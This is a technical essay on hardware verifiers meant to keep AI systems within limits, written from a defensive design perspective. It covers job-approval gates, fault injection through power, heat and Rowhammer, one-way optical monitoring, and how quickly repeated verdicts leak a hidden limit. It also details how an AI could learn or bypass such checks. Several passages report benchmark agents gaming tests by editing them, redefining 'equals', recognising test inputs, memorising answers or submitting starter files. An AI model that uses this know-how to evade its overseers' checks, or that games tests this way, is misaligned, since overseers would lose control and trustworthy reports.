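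FlexHEG also remains mostly a plan. Petrie and Aarne aimed for large-scale deployment by 2027, but they estimate that chips with the feature built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace the others in frontier AI development, counting from when a manufacturer starts work. The IFP essay proposes a three-year programme, costing around $30 million, to produce a mature prototype. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably break the best enclosures available today. Their designs are mainly a defence against states and chip owners, and the reports describe a runaway AI chiefly as a danger that agreed rules might prevent.

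### Approving whole jobs

*WADJET* (El-Hadedy, November 2026) proposes a design that keeps the judgement programmable but moves it away from the gate that enforces it. The paper starts from how software controls an accelerator, a circuit that does the heavy arithmetic for an AI model. The software writes numbers into the accelerator's registers one at a time, giving the locations of the inputs, the model's weights and the output, then the matrix sizes. The last write sets a start bit, and the accelerator runs whatever operation the registers describe.

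Checking each write separately isn't enough. Suppose a pump command has two parts, a speed and a duration, and the owner has approved "100 for one minute" and "20 for ten hours". Software could combine the first speed with the second duration and run the pump at 100 for ten hours, although each part came from an approved command.

WADJET therefore approves whole jobs. A separate computer, the authority, encrypts all twelve register writes together and adds a sequence number and a tag, a check value that only someone with the secret key can compute. The AI's machine delivers this package but can't alter it without invalidating the tag. A gate made of FPGA logic, on the only route to the accelerator's registers, decrypts the job and holds it back. It releases the job only if

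tag is valid and s > last

where s is the job's sequence number and "last" is the highest number it has accepted so far. The gate sets "last" to s before it sends anything on, so each approval works only once. Then it performs the twelve writes itself, with the start bit at the end.

El-Hadedy first compared the rules in a software model, mixing pairs of approved jobs in 11,000 attempts. When the model checked a tag on each write, the accelerator started an unapproved job in 8,000 attempts, and the other 3,000 mixtures happened to equal an approved job. The whole-job rule released none of the 11,000 mixtures. On real hardware, a small language model needed 210 jobs for each pass. The gate released all 21,000 approved jobs from 100 passes and none of 14,700 attacks (12,600 altered jobs and 2,100 repeats). After every rejection, the next approved job went through normally.

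The attacks were all of types El-Hadedy had planned for, so a proof matters more than the number of attacks. A program proved 33 properties of the gate's design for all possible inputs in about 15 seconds, including that no write leaves the gate without a valid tag and a new sequence number. When El-Hadedy planted twelve faults in the design, the proof correctly failed each time. The proof covers the design's source code, not the finished circuit, and assumes the cipher is correct. Starting a job through the gate takes about 13 microseconds instead of 3, which adds between 0.5% and 1.4% to the accelerator's running time.

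The gate executes no instructions, and its final test is a comparison with a stored number. Unlike the guarantee processor, it doesn't need new firmware when the rules change, because the rules are on the authority's computer, out of the AI's reach. The protection this gives depends on what the authority can judge. In the experiments, the authority fixed the locations and sizes of the matrices but not their contents, so a model writing malicious code could send the same 210 jobs as a model writing a poem.

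El-Hadedy also lists what else has to be trustworthy: the gate's logic and configuration, the step that loads the secret key, and control over the FPGA's reset and clock. On the chip used in the experiments, software on the main processor can reset the FPGA or load a different configuration. A reset erases the key and the record of used approvals. A finished product would have to confine these controls to the processor's protected mode, which the prototype doesn't yet do. Until then, an AI with enough control of that processor could replace the gate without breaking the cipher.

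## Whether power, heat and faults give the AI a way in

The gate in El-Hadedy's prototype is on the same chip as the processor that can reset it, so the two may share a power supply and can warm each other. Non-interference proofs and Tiwari and colleagues' tracking don't cover these effects. They can show that the AI has no logical write path, meaning no route of wires and signals by which it could change the verifier, but the AI might still have a physical path.

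Chips work reliably only within their rated operating conditions. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021) lists the main ones as supply voltage, clock stability, temperature and electromagnetic field, and explains that a short dip in voltage can flip bits or make a processor skip an instruction. The paper's attack on AMD's secure processor needed equipment wired to the circuit board, which an AI doesn't have. But an AI does affect how hard its own processors work, and therefore how much current they draw and heat they give off.

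### How circuits disturb each other

Power is the most direct link. When one circuit draws more current, the voltage falls a little for every other circuit on the same supply. The survey *On the Security Challenges and Risks of Multi-Tenant FPGAs in the Cloud* (2020) gives the size of the drop as

V_drop = I × R + L × (dI/dt)

Here I is the current, R is the resistance of the supply path, L is its inductance (the property that opposes changes in current), and dI/dt is how fast the current changes. Suppose R is half a milliohm and L is 10 picohenries. A steady 100 amperes then lowers the voltage by 0.05 volts, and a jump of 50 amperes within 10 nanoseconds lowers it by another 0.05 volts while the jump lasts. Many chips run at about 1 volt, so the two drops together are a tenth of the supply voltage. Ordinary software affects both terms whenever it switches between heavy work and idling.

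A shared clock is another link, because software that can speed it up leaves every circuit on it less time to finish. Heat spreads from a busy chip to its neighbours and can slow their gates. Current in one wire induces a small voltage in nearby wires, and densely packed memory cells can disturb the charge in adjacent ones. Particles from cosmic radiation also occasionally flip stored bits, but an AI can't control them.

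How long a fault lasts depends on whether it hits a gate or a stored bit. A gate that gives a wrong output during a voltage dip recovers when the voltage does, but a flipped bit stays flipped until something rewrites it. Suppose the pump comparator keeps its limit of 100 in a register, as 01100100. Flipping any one of the five zeros raises the limit, to 101, 102, 108, 116 or 228, and a limit of 228 lets a command of 150 through. An AI that caused this flip would have changed the limit without sending the register anything. If the limit is built into the gates instead, there is no stored bit to flip, and only permanent damage to the chip could have a lasting effect.

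Most FPGAs hold their configuration in memory cells, so a flipped bit there can change the circuit. *FLARE* (2025) describes an earlier attack that put faults into a configuration while the FPGA was loading it, which persisted in the finished circuit. A designer who puts a verifier on an FPGA should therefore have the chip check its configuration after loading and at intervals from then on.

### Faults across a shared FPGA

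In *FPGAhammer* (2018), Krautter, Gnad and Tahoori placed two users' circuits, which shared only a power supply, in separate areas of one FPGA. One user's circuit was a cipher, and the other's drew current in sharp bursts. The bursts lowered the voltage enough to cause errors in the cipher, and the errors were precise enough to reveal its secret key. The attack worked on three boards of the same model, although some were more susceptible than others.

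The errors come from breaking a rule that every clocked circuit has to satisfy:

clock period > register delay + longest path through the gates + set-up time − clock skew

A register captures the gates' result at each tick of the clock. The set-up time is how long that result must hold steady before the tick, and the skew is the difference between the tick's arrival times at two registers. Lower voltage slows the gates, so signals take longer to travel the path. If the right-hand side exceeds the clock period, the register captures a wrong or out-of-date value.

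The attacker in this experiment could load its own circuits onto the victim's chip. An AI that could do this anywhere on El-Hadedy's FPGA would hardly need a voltage fault, because it could replace the gate. The result matters more for an FPGA that confines each user to one area, where the AI could load its own circuits but couldn't change the verifier's.

A cruder version of the attack crashes the chip. Krautter and colleagues describe earlier work in which circuits using about 12% of an FPGA's logic crashed the whole device, always before any subtler fault appeared. In their own crash tests, the FPGA lost its configuration. If the verifier is fail-closed, the motor then stops.

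Gnad, Rapp and colleagues call attacks through the shared power network "very hard to isolate", and their countermeasure is to check configurations for dangerous circuits before loading them. It is hard to know which circuits to look for. Many early attacks used loops of gates, which a checker can recognise, but *FLARE* cites a later attack that used short circuits inside the FPGA instead. Giving the verifier its own chip avoids the need to recognise every harmful design.

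A separate chip may still share a power supply unit, which converts mains electricity for the whole computer. In *C3APSULe* (2020), Giechaskiel, Rasmussen and Szefer used a shared unit to send signals from one FPGA board to another, and from a CPU and a GPU to an FPGA, without modifying the boards. *Security of Cloud FPGAs* (2020) reports a rate of 6.1 bits per second for this kind of channel and notes that regulators on the boards absorb some of the voltage fluctuation. At that rate, sending an eight-character password takes about ten seconds.

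The GPU-to-FPGA case resembles an AI and a verifier in the same server, so putting the verifier on a separate board doesn't fully isolate it from the AI. But these experiments sent information to a receiver built to detect tiny changes in voltage, and they didn't make a working circuit give wrong answers. *Remote Attacks on FPGA*, a thesis from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, reports voltage faults in other parts of the same system, but its attacks on other chips that share the power supply work by measuring power. The published evidence for induced faults is therefore much stronger within a chip than between boards.

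### Disturbed memory in GPUs

A computer's main memory stores each bit as a small electric charge. Rapid, repeated access to one row of cells can drain charge from neighboring rows and flip their bits, an effect called Rowhammer. Researchers found it in ordinary computer memory more than a decade ago. *GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated it on an Nvidia A6000, a workstation GPU. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) reports that a single flipped bit cut a machine-learning model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%.

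That first attack produced about 16 flips per gigabyte. A year later, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, got about 114,000 per gigabyte on the same GPU model, and between 72,000 and 377,000 across four models.

Nvidia's recommended defence had been error-correcting memory, which on these cards apparently stores one extra byte for every 16. This can repair one flipped bit and detect two, but with three the repair can be wrong. At the old rate, flips almost never fell close enough together to matter. In tests with the correction off, Lin and colleagues found 387 double flips and two triple flips within single 16-byte blocks. With the correction on, they still gained administrator control of the host computer after about four days of preparation.

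The attack needs no special privileges, but the attacker must be able to run its own programs on the GPU. An AI agent that writes and runs GPU code could do this, but an AI that only returns text probably couldn't, because it has very little control over the order in which its GPU reads memory. The type of memory also matters. Lin and colleagues induced no flips on the GPUs they tested with high-bandwidth memory, the type in data-centre chips such as the H100, or on newer cards with the same type of memory as the A6000. They warn that later work might extend the method.

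Suggested countermeasures include stronger correction codes, integrity checks on memory, and memory chips that count accesses to each row and refresh its neighbours before their bits flip. An administrator can also watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, but the GPU's count of these errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand.

Isolation is supposed to prevent administrator control of the host, so this work is stronger evidence against software checks than against fixed circuits. The four-instruction pump program keeps its limit in cell 500, where an attacker might flip a bit or, after taking over the machine, change the number. A comparator built from gates has no memory of this kind.

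A widely reported demonstration by the security company Eclypsium, covered by CNN's Lyngaas (2026) in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, sounds similar but worked differently. According to the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026), in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人*, the researchers behind the October 2026 demonstration took less than a minute to alter a model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers. One altered model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan, and another advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home.

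Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, reports that the attack went through the firmware and software of the computers running the model. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes the central finding, that a "sufficiently privileged component" can alter the model in memory after the usual checks have finished. This is a logical write path, which involved no voltage dip or charge leakage. According to 何, Nvidia replied that strong memory access protections block such attacks. The research is a good reason to keep a verifier's limit out of the AI's host memory, but it isn't evidence of physical coupling.

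### Voltage that software can set

Processors save energy by adjusting their voltage and clock speed, and privileged software can often change these settings. Krautter and colleagues cite an earlier attack in which software misused poorly secured power management to cause faults elsewhere on the same chip, extract a cipher key and gain higher privileges. In the Plundervolt attack of 2019, researchers used software to lower the voltage of Intel processors, which caused wrong calculations inside protected programs. Intel responded with firmware updates that lock the voltage setting. *Do Not Trust Power Management* (2024) surveys such attacks as a way around trusted execution environments.

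These attacks need software control of a regulator that also supplies the target chip. An AI with administrator access to its own server might be able to control the regulator that supplies its own processor. A comparator on another board is safe from these attacks as long as the server can't control the comparator's regulator. Some regulators accept a voltage setting over a management link, so the designer should choose one whose output voltage is set by a fixed resistor.

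### A comparator on its own board

Moving the pump comparator off the AI's chip removes some of these couplings and weakens others:

| Coupling | On the AI's chip | Own board, shared supply unit | Own board, own supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage drops | Faults shown on FPGAs | Leaks shown, with regulators absorbing part of the effect | Only through the mains |
| Software-set voltage or clock | Faults shown | Only if software can adjust the shared unit | None |
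| Heat | Direct | Through the air and the casing | Through the air, if nearby |
| Memory disturbance | Only if it keeps its limit in that memory | None | None |
| Cosmic radiation | Random | Random | Random |

The comparator is also very hard to disrupt by slowing it down. Its longest path, from the lowest command bit to the verdict, runs through five gates. If each gate takes 10 nanoseconds, the verdict is ready after 50. If the pump accepts one command per millisecond, the gates would have to become 20,000 times slower before the motor could act on an out-of-date verdict. A fast cipher circuit has far less slack. Gates stop working long before they slow that much, so the board also needs a simple voltage monitor that disconnects the motor whenever the supply leaves its rated range. A temperature cut-out can do the same for heat.

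The command wires also need care, because they carry voltages that may not be clearly 0 or 1. The comparator could read a voltage halfway between the two as 0 while the motor reads it as 1, so that the comparator passes 22 but the motor receives 150. A single receiver that turns each incoming voltage into a clean bit and sends it to both prevents this. The AI might also change the command just after the comparator has passed it. A register that holds each command until the next one is due prevents that change, and the comparator should keep checking the register's output so that a bit flipped after the first check still leads to a block.

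Optical isolation protects against surges on the same wires. Each bit travels as light from a small lamp to a sensor across an insulating gap. No current crosses, so a voltage spike on the AI's side cannot reach the comparator's gates unless it is large enough to break down the gap. The link also carries data in only one direction.

There is no proof that a designer has thought of every physical route. In *flexHEG*, a talk on sealed AI hardware, Dalrymple (2025) says that software free of exploitable bugs is clearly possible, but that securing hardware against electromagnetic and physical attacks is "less clearly possible". Dalrymple is still fairly optimistic, because physical effects have to cross a boundary and weaken with distance. Besides using tamper sensors like those in the flexHEG reports, a designer can try to list everything that crosses the boundary and add noise to mask any signals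 that leak. The talk is mostly about owners and governments who can get at a chip with tools. For a comparator whose only opponent is software, the list is short: the power supply, the command wires, the line to the motor and the surrounding air.

### Outputs that reveal a fault

The original comparator has one output, where 1 means block and 0 means pass. This is a poor choice, because a broken wire or a dead power supply also gives 0. A self-checking comparator has two outputs that should always be opposites, which engineers call a two-rail output. The second output comes from its own seven gates, working on inverted copies of the command bits, n7 to n0:

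allow = n7 AND (n6 OR n5 OR (n4 AND n3 AND (n2 OR (n1 AND n0))))

The "allow" rule is the inverse of the blocking rule, so it gives 1 for a command of 100 and 0 for 101. Two switches in series control the motor line. One closes only when "allow" is 1, and the other only when "block" is 0.

| Allow | Block | Cause | Motor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Command of 100 or less | Receives the command |
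| 0 | 1 | Command above 100 | Receives nothing |
| 0 | 0 | Fault or loss of power | Receives nothing |
| 1 | 1 | Fault | Receives nothing |

For a command of 150, the correct outputs are 0 and 1. A fault in either set of gates can change only one output, which leaves the motor disconnected. The motor also stays disconnected if a voltage drop pulls both outputs to 0 or a disturbance pushes both to 1. To let the command through, a disturbance would have to raise the first output and lower the second. Sudhakar's proof assumes that no gate fails, whereas this design needs only the weaker assumption that no fault moves the two outputs in opposite directions.

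If "block" sticks at 0, the fault stays hidden until a command above 100 arrives, because commands up to 100 still give the correct pair of outputs. An AI that never sends such a command would leave the fault undiscovered, and a second fault could occur in the meantime. The designer should therefore have a separate circuit send a test command of 150 at regular intervals, with the motor disconnected, and raise an alarm if the outputs are wrong.

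### Two comparators and the faults they share

A plant owner who wants more protection can put two comparators in series, so that a command reaches the motor only if both pass it. Suppose each fails open, meaning that it starts to pass everything, with a probability of one in a million per hour. If the failures are independent, the probability that both fail in the same hour is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹²

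or one in a trillion. Now suppose that 5% of faults hit both comparators at once, perhaps because a surge damages both or because they come from the same bad batch. Engineers call this common-cause failure. The joint rate becomes

0.05 × 10⁻⁶ + (0.95 × 10⁻⁶)² ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁸

or about five in 100 million per hour. That is 50,000 times the first answer, and almost all of it comes from the shared faults. The second comparator has made the system 20 times safer instead of a million times. A third would hardly help if the shared faults hit all three.

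The figure of one in a trillion also holds only if somebody finds and replaces a failed comparator within the hour. If nobody tests the comparators for a year, each has a 0.9% chance of having failed by the end, and the chance that two independent ones have both failed is about one in 13,000. Shared faults add about one in 2,300 to that chance. Testing more often quickly reduces the first risk, but a shared fault still leaves the motor unprotected from the moment it occurs until the next test.

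The 5% is only an illustration, but assuming independence without measuring it has misled engineers before. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, a 1986 paper by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, describes a test of 27 programs that students at two American universities had written separately from one specification for a simplified missile-defence problem. Knight and Leveson ran every program on the same million test cases. The programs were reliable, failing on about 700 cases each on average, and six never failed. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs should have failed together on roughly 130 cases. They did so on 1,255, and in two of those cases eight programs failed at once.

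Those failures came from design mistakes, such as different programmers going wrong on the same difficult inputs, so the experiment can't be used to estimate how often a surge will damage two chips. It does show that separate teams are not enough to make failures independent. In an extreme case, two comparators wired from the same wrong data sheet would share the error completely.

Random failure rates are also a poor guide if the AI can cause faults, since it would look for faults that affect both comparators. If it could disturb a shared power supply, an estimate that 5% of failures are shared would be meaningless. Separate regulators, different types of chip and limits taken from different sources all reduce what the comparators have in common. Cutting the shared proportion from 5% to 0.5% would lower the joint failure rate to about five in a billion per hour, which no number of identical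 comparators on the same supply could achieve.

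## Whether it matters that the AI can watch the verifier

A circuit that the AI can observe but not modify needs a connection to the AI's machine. An ordinary wire that carries the comparator's verdict to that machine can also carry a voltage back to the circuit. Even if the connection worked in only one direction, an AI that knows what a check tests might find a way to pass it without doing what the owner wanted.

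### A view through glass

The most relevant design for a one-way view comes from work on treaties between rival states. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a foreign inspector who wants evidence that an operator's data centre did no undeclared work. A device on every cable connecting the data centre to the outside world sends the inspector hashes of the traffic. The inspector can later demand the data behind any hash, which go to a facility that checks them without revealing them. Neither side trusts a chip that the other might have tampered with, but the operator needs to know that the inspector receives only hashes, and the inspector needs to know that the hashes are genuine.

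The two sides therefore watch each other's chips through parts that contain no electronics. A passive splitter is a pair of glass strands fused together, or a pattern etched into a glass chip, that divides incoming light between two fibres. Each fibre carries the whole signal, but dimmer. An isolator passes light in only one direction, so someone watching through it can't send anything back. Cankaya, in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, calls the complete apparatus a "border patrol device". The glass parts are much easier to inspect than a chip because they have no transistors or firmware.

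A splitter also copies anything hidden in the signal. A sender could encode a message in the gaps between packets of data, so the device retimes the packets, holding them for about 10 milliseconds and releasing them on a fixed schedule. The device also receives each signal and transmits a new one, which removes information hidden in properties of the light such as polarisation. Some fields in a packet's header have to be random for security reasons, and these could hide messages too. To choose their values, each side commits to a number by sending its hash, then both reveal their numbers, and the device combines the two so that neither side controls the result.

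Some channels for hidden data remain. The number of packets in each 10-millisecond window could still carry up to 19 bits, or about 1,900 bits a second, unless the device also fixes how many packets each connection sends. The AI's replies can carry far more. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a fully used cluster of 200,000 GPUs could hide 40 megabits a second in its choice of words, even if the inspector re-runs the model to check its output. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* adds that someone might smuggle data around the monitored cables. The device, which the team has tested only in a software simulation, is one part of a wider verification system that Cankaya outlines in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*.

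Cankaya and colleagues designed all this for states that distrust each other, but the optical parts work the same way when an AI is watching its own verifier. On the pump, the comparator could send its verdict as light. A splitter would direct part of the light to the switch on the motor line and the rest to the AI's machine, with an isolator in the AI's branch. A register would release each verdict at a fixed moment in the one-millisecond command cycle. The AI would see every verdict but couldn't reach the comparator through that fibre.

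### Rules that hold when the AI knows them

The pump's limit works just as well if the AI knows it. If the owner gives the AI the number 100, the wiring diagram and the full list of 256 verdicts, the comparator still blocks the same 155 commands. The AI can choose more precisely among the permitted speeds, but it could already use all of them.

Seeing the verdicts could help the AI if the comparator broke. An AI that saw the result of the regular test command of 150 would learn of a fault as soon as the engineers did. When a test fails, the test circuit should therefore keep the motor disconnected as well as raise the alarm.

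The designer has to keep any secret key hidden but can safely publish the rest of the circuit. If the AI could read the secret key of Forzani's kill switch or El-Hadedy's gate, the circuit would accept the AI's forgeries while still working exactly as designed.

A proxy, which is something easy to measure that stands in for what the owner really wants, also works less well when the AI knows it. For example, a limit of 100 on a pump's speed is an exact rule about speed but only a proxy for preventing wear. An AI that doesn't know the limit might stay well below it, while an AI that does might run the pump at 100 all the time and wear it out.

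*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) came close to testing what AIs do when they can observe a verifier but not change it. It gave coding agents tasks in which the tests contradicted the written instructions, so an agent could pass only by breaking the instructions. When agents could both read and edit the tests, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 54% of the tasks in one set. Making the tests read-only stopped the editing and reduced cheating most in models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which had mainly cheated by editing tests. But agents could still write code that recognised a particular test and returned the answer needed to pass it, or that returned an object with "equals" redefined so that every comparison succeeded.

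An agent can cheat a software test by redefining "equals" because the test runs the agent's code. A fixed circuit prevents this, since a pump command is eight voltages and can't change how a set of gates computes "greater than". The agent can still cheat by recognising the test, which works against any check that uses a known sample, whatever the checker is made of.

Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to almost nothing, but it also made the agents worse at ordinary tasks. Zhong and colleagues also tried leaving the tests visible and letting agents stop and report a faulty task to a human. This cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9%, but it helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. These models are more than a year old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

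*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how far scores on visible tests can differ from what the tests are meant to measure. Its 30 programming tasks range from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check each feature separately, and hidden tests check the same features in combination. Every model tested could pass nearly all the visible tests. On tasks of under 10,000 lines, the hidden score was at worst 21 percentage points lower than the visible score, but on those above 25,000 lines the gap reached 100 points. One agent's 2,900-line "compiler" looked up memorised answers to the test inputs.

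Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", which seems too strong. More capable models had smaller gaps, so some of the failures probably came from limited ability rather than from gaming the tests. Either way, the visible score was a poor guide for the developer.

### How much a verdict reveals

An AI that can't see a rule can still learn about it from the verdicts. A verdict has two possible values, so k verdicts can come out in at most 2ᵏ ways and can't reliably distinguish more than 2ᵏ possible rules. Each verdict therefore gives the AI at most one bit of information about the rule on average.

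The owner should assume that the AI knows the pump's limit, even if the owner keeps it secret. An 8-bit limit has 256 possible values, and each well-chosen command can halve the number that remain, so eight verdicts are enough to identify it. With a limit of 100, the comparator would block five of the eight commands. An alarm on the third block, like the one suggested for use with Guillotine, would only slow the search. An AI that never risked a third block could still identify any 8-bit limit within 23 commands, or 23 milliseconds at the pump's usual rate.

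An exact match to a 64-bit secret is much harder to find this way, because each failed guess eliminates only one of the 18 billion billion possibilities. The first failure reveals less than 10⁻¹⁹ of a bit. At a thousand guesses a second, trying half the possibilities would take about 290 million years.

That figure holds only if the circuit always takes the same time to answer. If it compares the bits in order and stops at the first difference, the AI can tell from the response time how many bits were right. It then learns at least one bit of the secret from each failure.

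| Hidden value | How the circuit responds | Most commands needed to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit limit | Pass or block, with no alarm | 8 |
| 8-bit limit | Alarm on the third block | 23 |
| 8-bit limit | Alarm on the second block | 255 |
| 64-bit secret | Match or no match, at a fixed time | About 18 billion billion |
| 64-bit secret | Stops at the first wrong bit | 64 |

The remedy is to compare all 64 bits every time and release the verdict at a fixed moment, as the retiming register does on the pump.

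### How repeated questions wear out a test

Statisticians have a similar problem with test data. A researcher who builds a predictive model usually sets some data aside, called a holdout set, to test the model at the end. The test is fair because the model doesn't depend on those data. If the researcher sees the result, adjusts the model and tests it again on the same holdout set, the model begins to depend on it.

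Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, in *The reusable holdout* (2015), simulated an analyst who makes this mistake. They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label of −1 or +1, and split them evenly into a training set and a holdout set. The labels had no connection to the attributes, so no model could truly do better than 50%. The analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training set. The resulting model scored over 63% on the holdout set.

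A rough calculation shows where the extra 13 points came from. To qualify, an attribute needed a correlation of at least 0.01 with the label in the holdout set, which is the typical size of a chance correlation among 10,000 records. Those that qualified averaged about 0.015. When the model adds up 500 of them, the coincidences push its total towards the right label by 500 × 0.015 = 7.5, against random variation of √500, or about 22.4. The expected score is

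Φ(7.5 / 22.4) ≈ Φ(0.33) ≈ 0.63

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z. Each coincidence is tiny, but the analyst had used the holdout set to choose 500 that pointed the same way.

A longer paper by the same group, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), gives a general bound. Suppose the holdout set has a probability β of giving a misleading answer to any question chosen in advance. If the analyst chooses a question after seeing k bits of earlier answers, that probability is at most 2ᵏβ. With β at one in a million, ten verdicts raise the bound to about one in a thousand. After 20 verdicts the bound is above 1, so it no longer limits the probability.

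The group's remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which stands between the analyst and the holdout set. For each question, it compares the answers from the training data and the holdout set. If the two roughly agree, it returns the training answer, so the analyst learns little more about the holdout set than that they agreed. If they differ, it returns the holdout answer with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. The number of questions it can handle grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, provided the number on which the two answers differ grows no faster than the square of that size. In the simulation with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false 63%.

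A simpler version called SparseValidate gives only yes-or-no answers and limits the number of questions and the number of failures. A thousand verdicts with at most two failures have only about half a million possible sequences, compared with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ if any number can fail. Enforcing the limits takes only two counters, which suit a circuit without instructions better than Thresholdout's random noise does. The guarantee also holds whatever the analyst's motives, so it covers an AI that is trying to beat the test.

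The budget still runs out eventually, and the owner then needs fresh data. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) criticises Thresholdout for tolerating only quadratically many bad hypotheses and proposes an alternative that, like SparseValidate, returns only yes or no. The pump's speed limit doesn't have this problem, because it stays equally effective however often the AI tests it.

### Limiting what the AI gets back

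*ArchEval v0.5* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, July 2026) is a benchmark of 20 chip-design problems, such as deciding which data a processor's cache should discard. AI agents work in one environment and submit their designs to a verifier that runs in another. They can't edit the verifier, its test workloads or its scoring rules, and they can't read the reference answers.

The paper lists four shortcuts that this separation doesn't prevent. An agent can tune its design too closely to the feedback it sees, exploit a difference between the score and the real objective, submit the starter design as its own, or submit something that doesn't match its written explanation. Wang and colleagues look for these in the logs of each session. Gemini 3.5 Flash submitted the starter files unchanged on two of six programming tasks in the setting with the least support. Gemma 4 31B described one mechanism for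 predicting a program's jumps and submitted a different one. Both cases are fairly mild, but the agent got around part of the task even though the verifier was intact.

ArchEval also restricts feedback. In two of its three settings, the session ends with the first valid score, so an agent can't use the verifier to search for a better design. In the third, agents get repeated scores, and all four agents matched or beat the reference designs overall. With neither repeated scores nor a simulator, three of the four did worse than the reference designs. The missing simulator probably explains much of that drop, but the results suggest that repeated feedback, which makes a test less reliable, can also help an agent do honest work.

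In their October 2026 paper on AI builders and verifiers, Sion and April propose a middle course. When the verifier finds a fault, the builder receives a reproducible counterexample: the input, what the program did and which requirement it broke. The builder never sees the test code or a suggested fix. After each repair, the verifier reruns all its tests, for at most three rounds in their study. This arrangement is meant to keep the builder from targeting the hidden tests.

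A counterexample reveals more than one bit, since the input alone may be hundreds of characters long. A builder could write a special case for that input without fixing the underlying fault. Re-running the other tests may catch this, but a fresh test of the same requirement would be a better safeguard. The study couldn't show how well the method resists gaming, because every program the builder wrote was already correct.

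The experiment did show that feedback can expose a faulty checker. The strongest set of tests blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs, mostly because the software that ran the tests called some of them without the inputs they needed. In one run, the builder pointed out this error and left its program unchanged. It would have had nothing to dispute if the checker had returned only "block". Running those tests properly reduced the number of wrongly blocked programs to eight.

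### Reasons to let the AI look

Letting the pump's AI see the limit prevents needless blocks. Otherwise it might send 120 when it could have sent 100, and the motor would receive nothing for that cycle.

One of the ArchEval tasks shows an agent working to a limit of this sort. The task allowed a cache design 256 bytes of extra storage, and a program counted the bits in each submission. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the weakest agent in most of the tests, worked out that this left one bit for each of the cache's 2,048 sets and stayed exactly within the limit. Knowing the limit helped it comply, but its design was slower than the standard one. Across all the tasks in that setting, it kept to the hard limits only 47% of the time, compared with 90% for GPT-5.5.

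The same openness lets outsiders check the verifier. The pump's owner could add another splitter and isolator on the command and verdict lines and send copies to an independent auditor, who could not interfere. At a thousand commands a second, with eight bits for each command and one for the verdict, the record would take up about 97 megabytes a day. An ordinary computer could recalculate every verdict from the published rule. If the record ever showed a command of 101 passing, the auditor would know that the comparator was faulty or that somebody had replaced it. An auditor who also had the pump's test results might notice that the safe limit was really 80.

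## Who designs, loads and updates the verifier

If the auditor is right that the pump's safe limit is 80, somebody has to change the comparator. Even if the AI can't write to the finished circuit, the people and tools that produced it could have changed it before installation, and so could an AI that took part in that work.

A designer starts with a specification, such as "block any command above 100", and writes it in a hardware description language, which describes circuits as text. A synthesis tool translates the text into gates, and a layout tool arranges them on a chip. According to HiPEAC's *Cybersecurity integrity of hardware supply chains*, an outside design house may produce the layout before a foundry turns it into masks, the patterned plates used to print circuits onto silicon. With an FPGA, the foundry supplies a blank chip and the owner loads the configuration.

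| Stage | Who could change the verifier | What an AI does or could do |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The engineer who sets the limit, or whoever wrote the data sheet | Already lists what needs protecting and drafts tests |
| Circuit design | The designer or an outside design house | Already writes and repairs circuit code |
| Synthesis and layout | Anyone who can alter the tools | Already works on designs up to the final layout |
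| Fabrication | The foundry and its mask makers | Could alter masks if it controlled the foundry's files |
| Configuration | Anyone who can write to the FPGA's configuration memory | Could load a new circuit if its machine reaches that memory |
| Installation | The technician and the parts supplier | Could order the parts or write the instructions |
| Update | Whoever holds the signing keys, switches or spare boards | Could write the new version |

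### AI in chip design

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) is a developer's personal account of working alone with a fleet of AI agents to go from an application to a foundry-ready chip design in five weeks. Software checked proofs at every layer. The paper's main conclusion is that AI now produces designs so fast that people can't use them without such proofs. Other developers are also starting to verify both software and hardware. Fonseca, in *Full-stack verification is the new trend*, reports that the company Harmonic does this with its AI agent Aristotle.

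AI is also used to look for weaknesses in existing designs. In *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026) used an automated workflow of AI agents to examine the gateway that handles requests to read or write settings in NVDLA, an AI accelerator whose design Nvidia has published. Each 50-bit request contains data, an address and the request type, but nothing that identifies the sender. The workflow listed what needed protecting, identified the missing check on the sender, and produced a test plan and test code. In simulation, the gateway accepted all 31 test requests and passed 30 of them to the accelerator's internal units. The other request used an address that was not assigned to any unit.

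If a gateway like this led to a verifier's settings, it could be used to change them. Hasan and colleagues don't claim that real products are vulnerable, because a chip maker may check requests before they reach the gateway. They also want simulation and formal proof to back up an AI's output. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) likewise finds that language models work best alongside simulators and formal tools. *VeriChat* (2026) warns that general-purpose chatbots invent facts in hardware security work.

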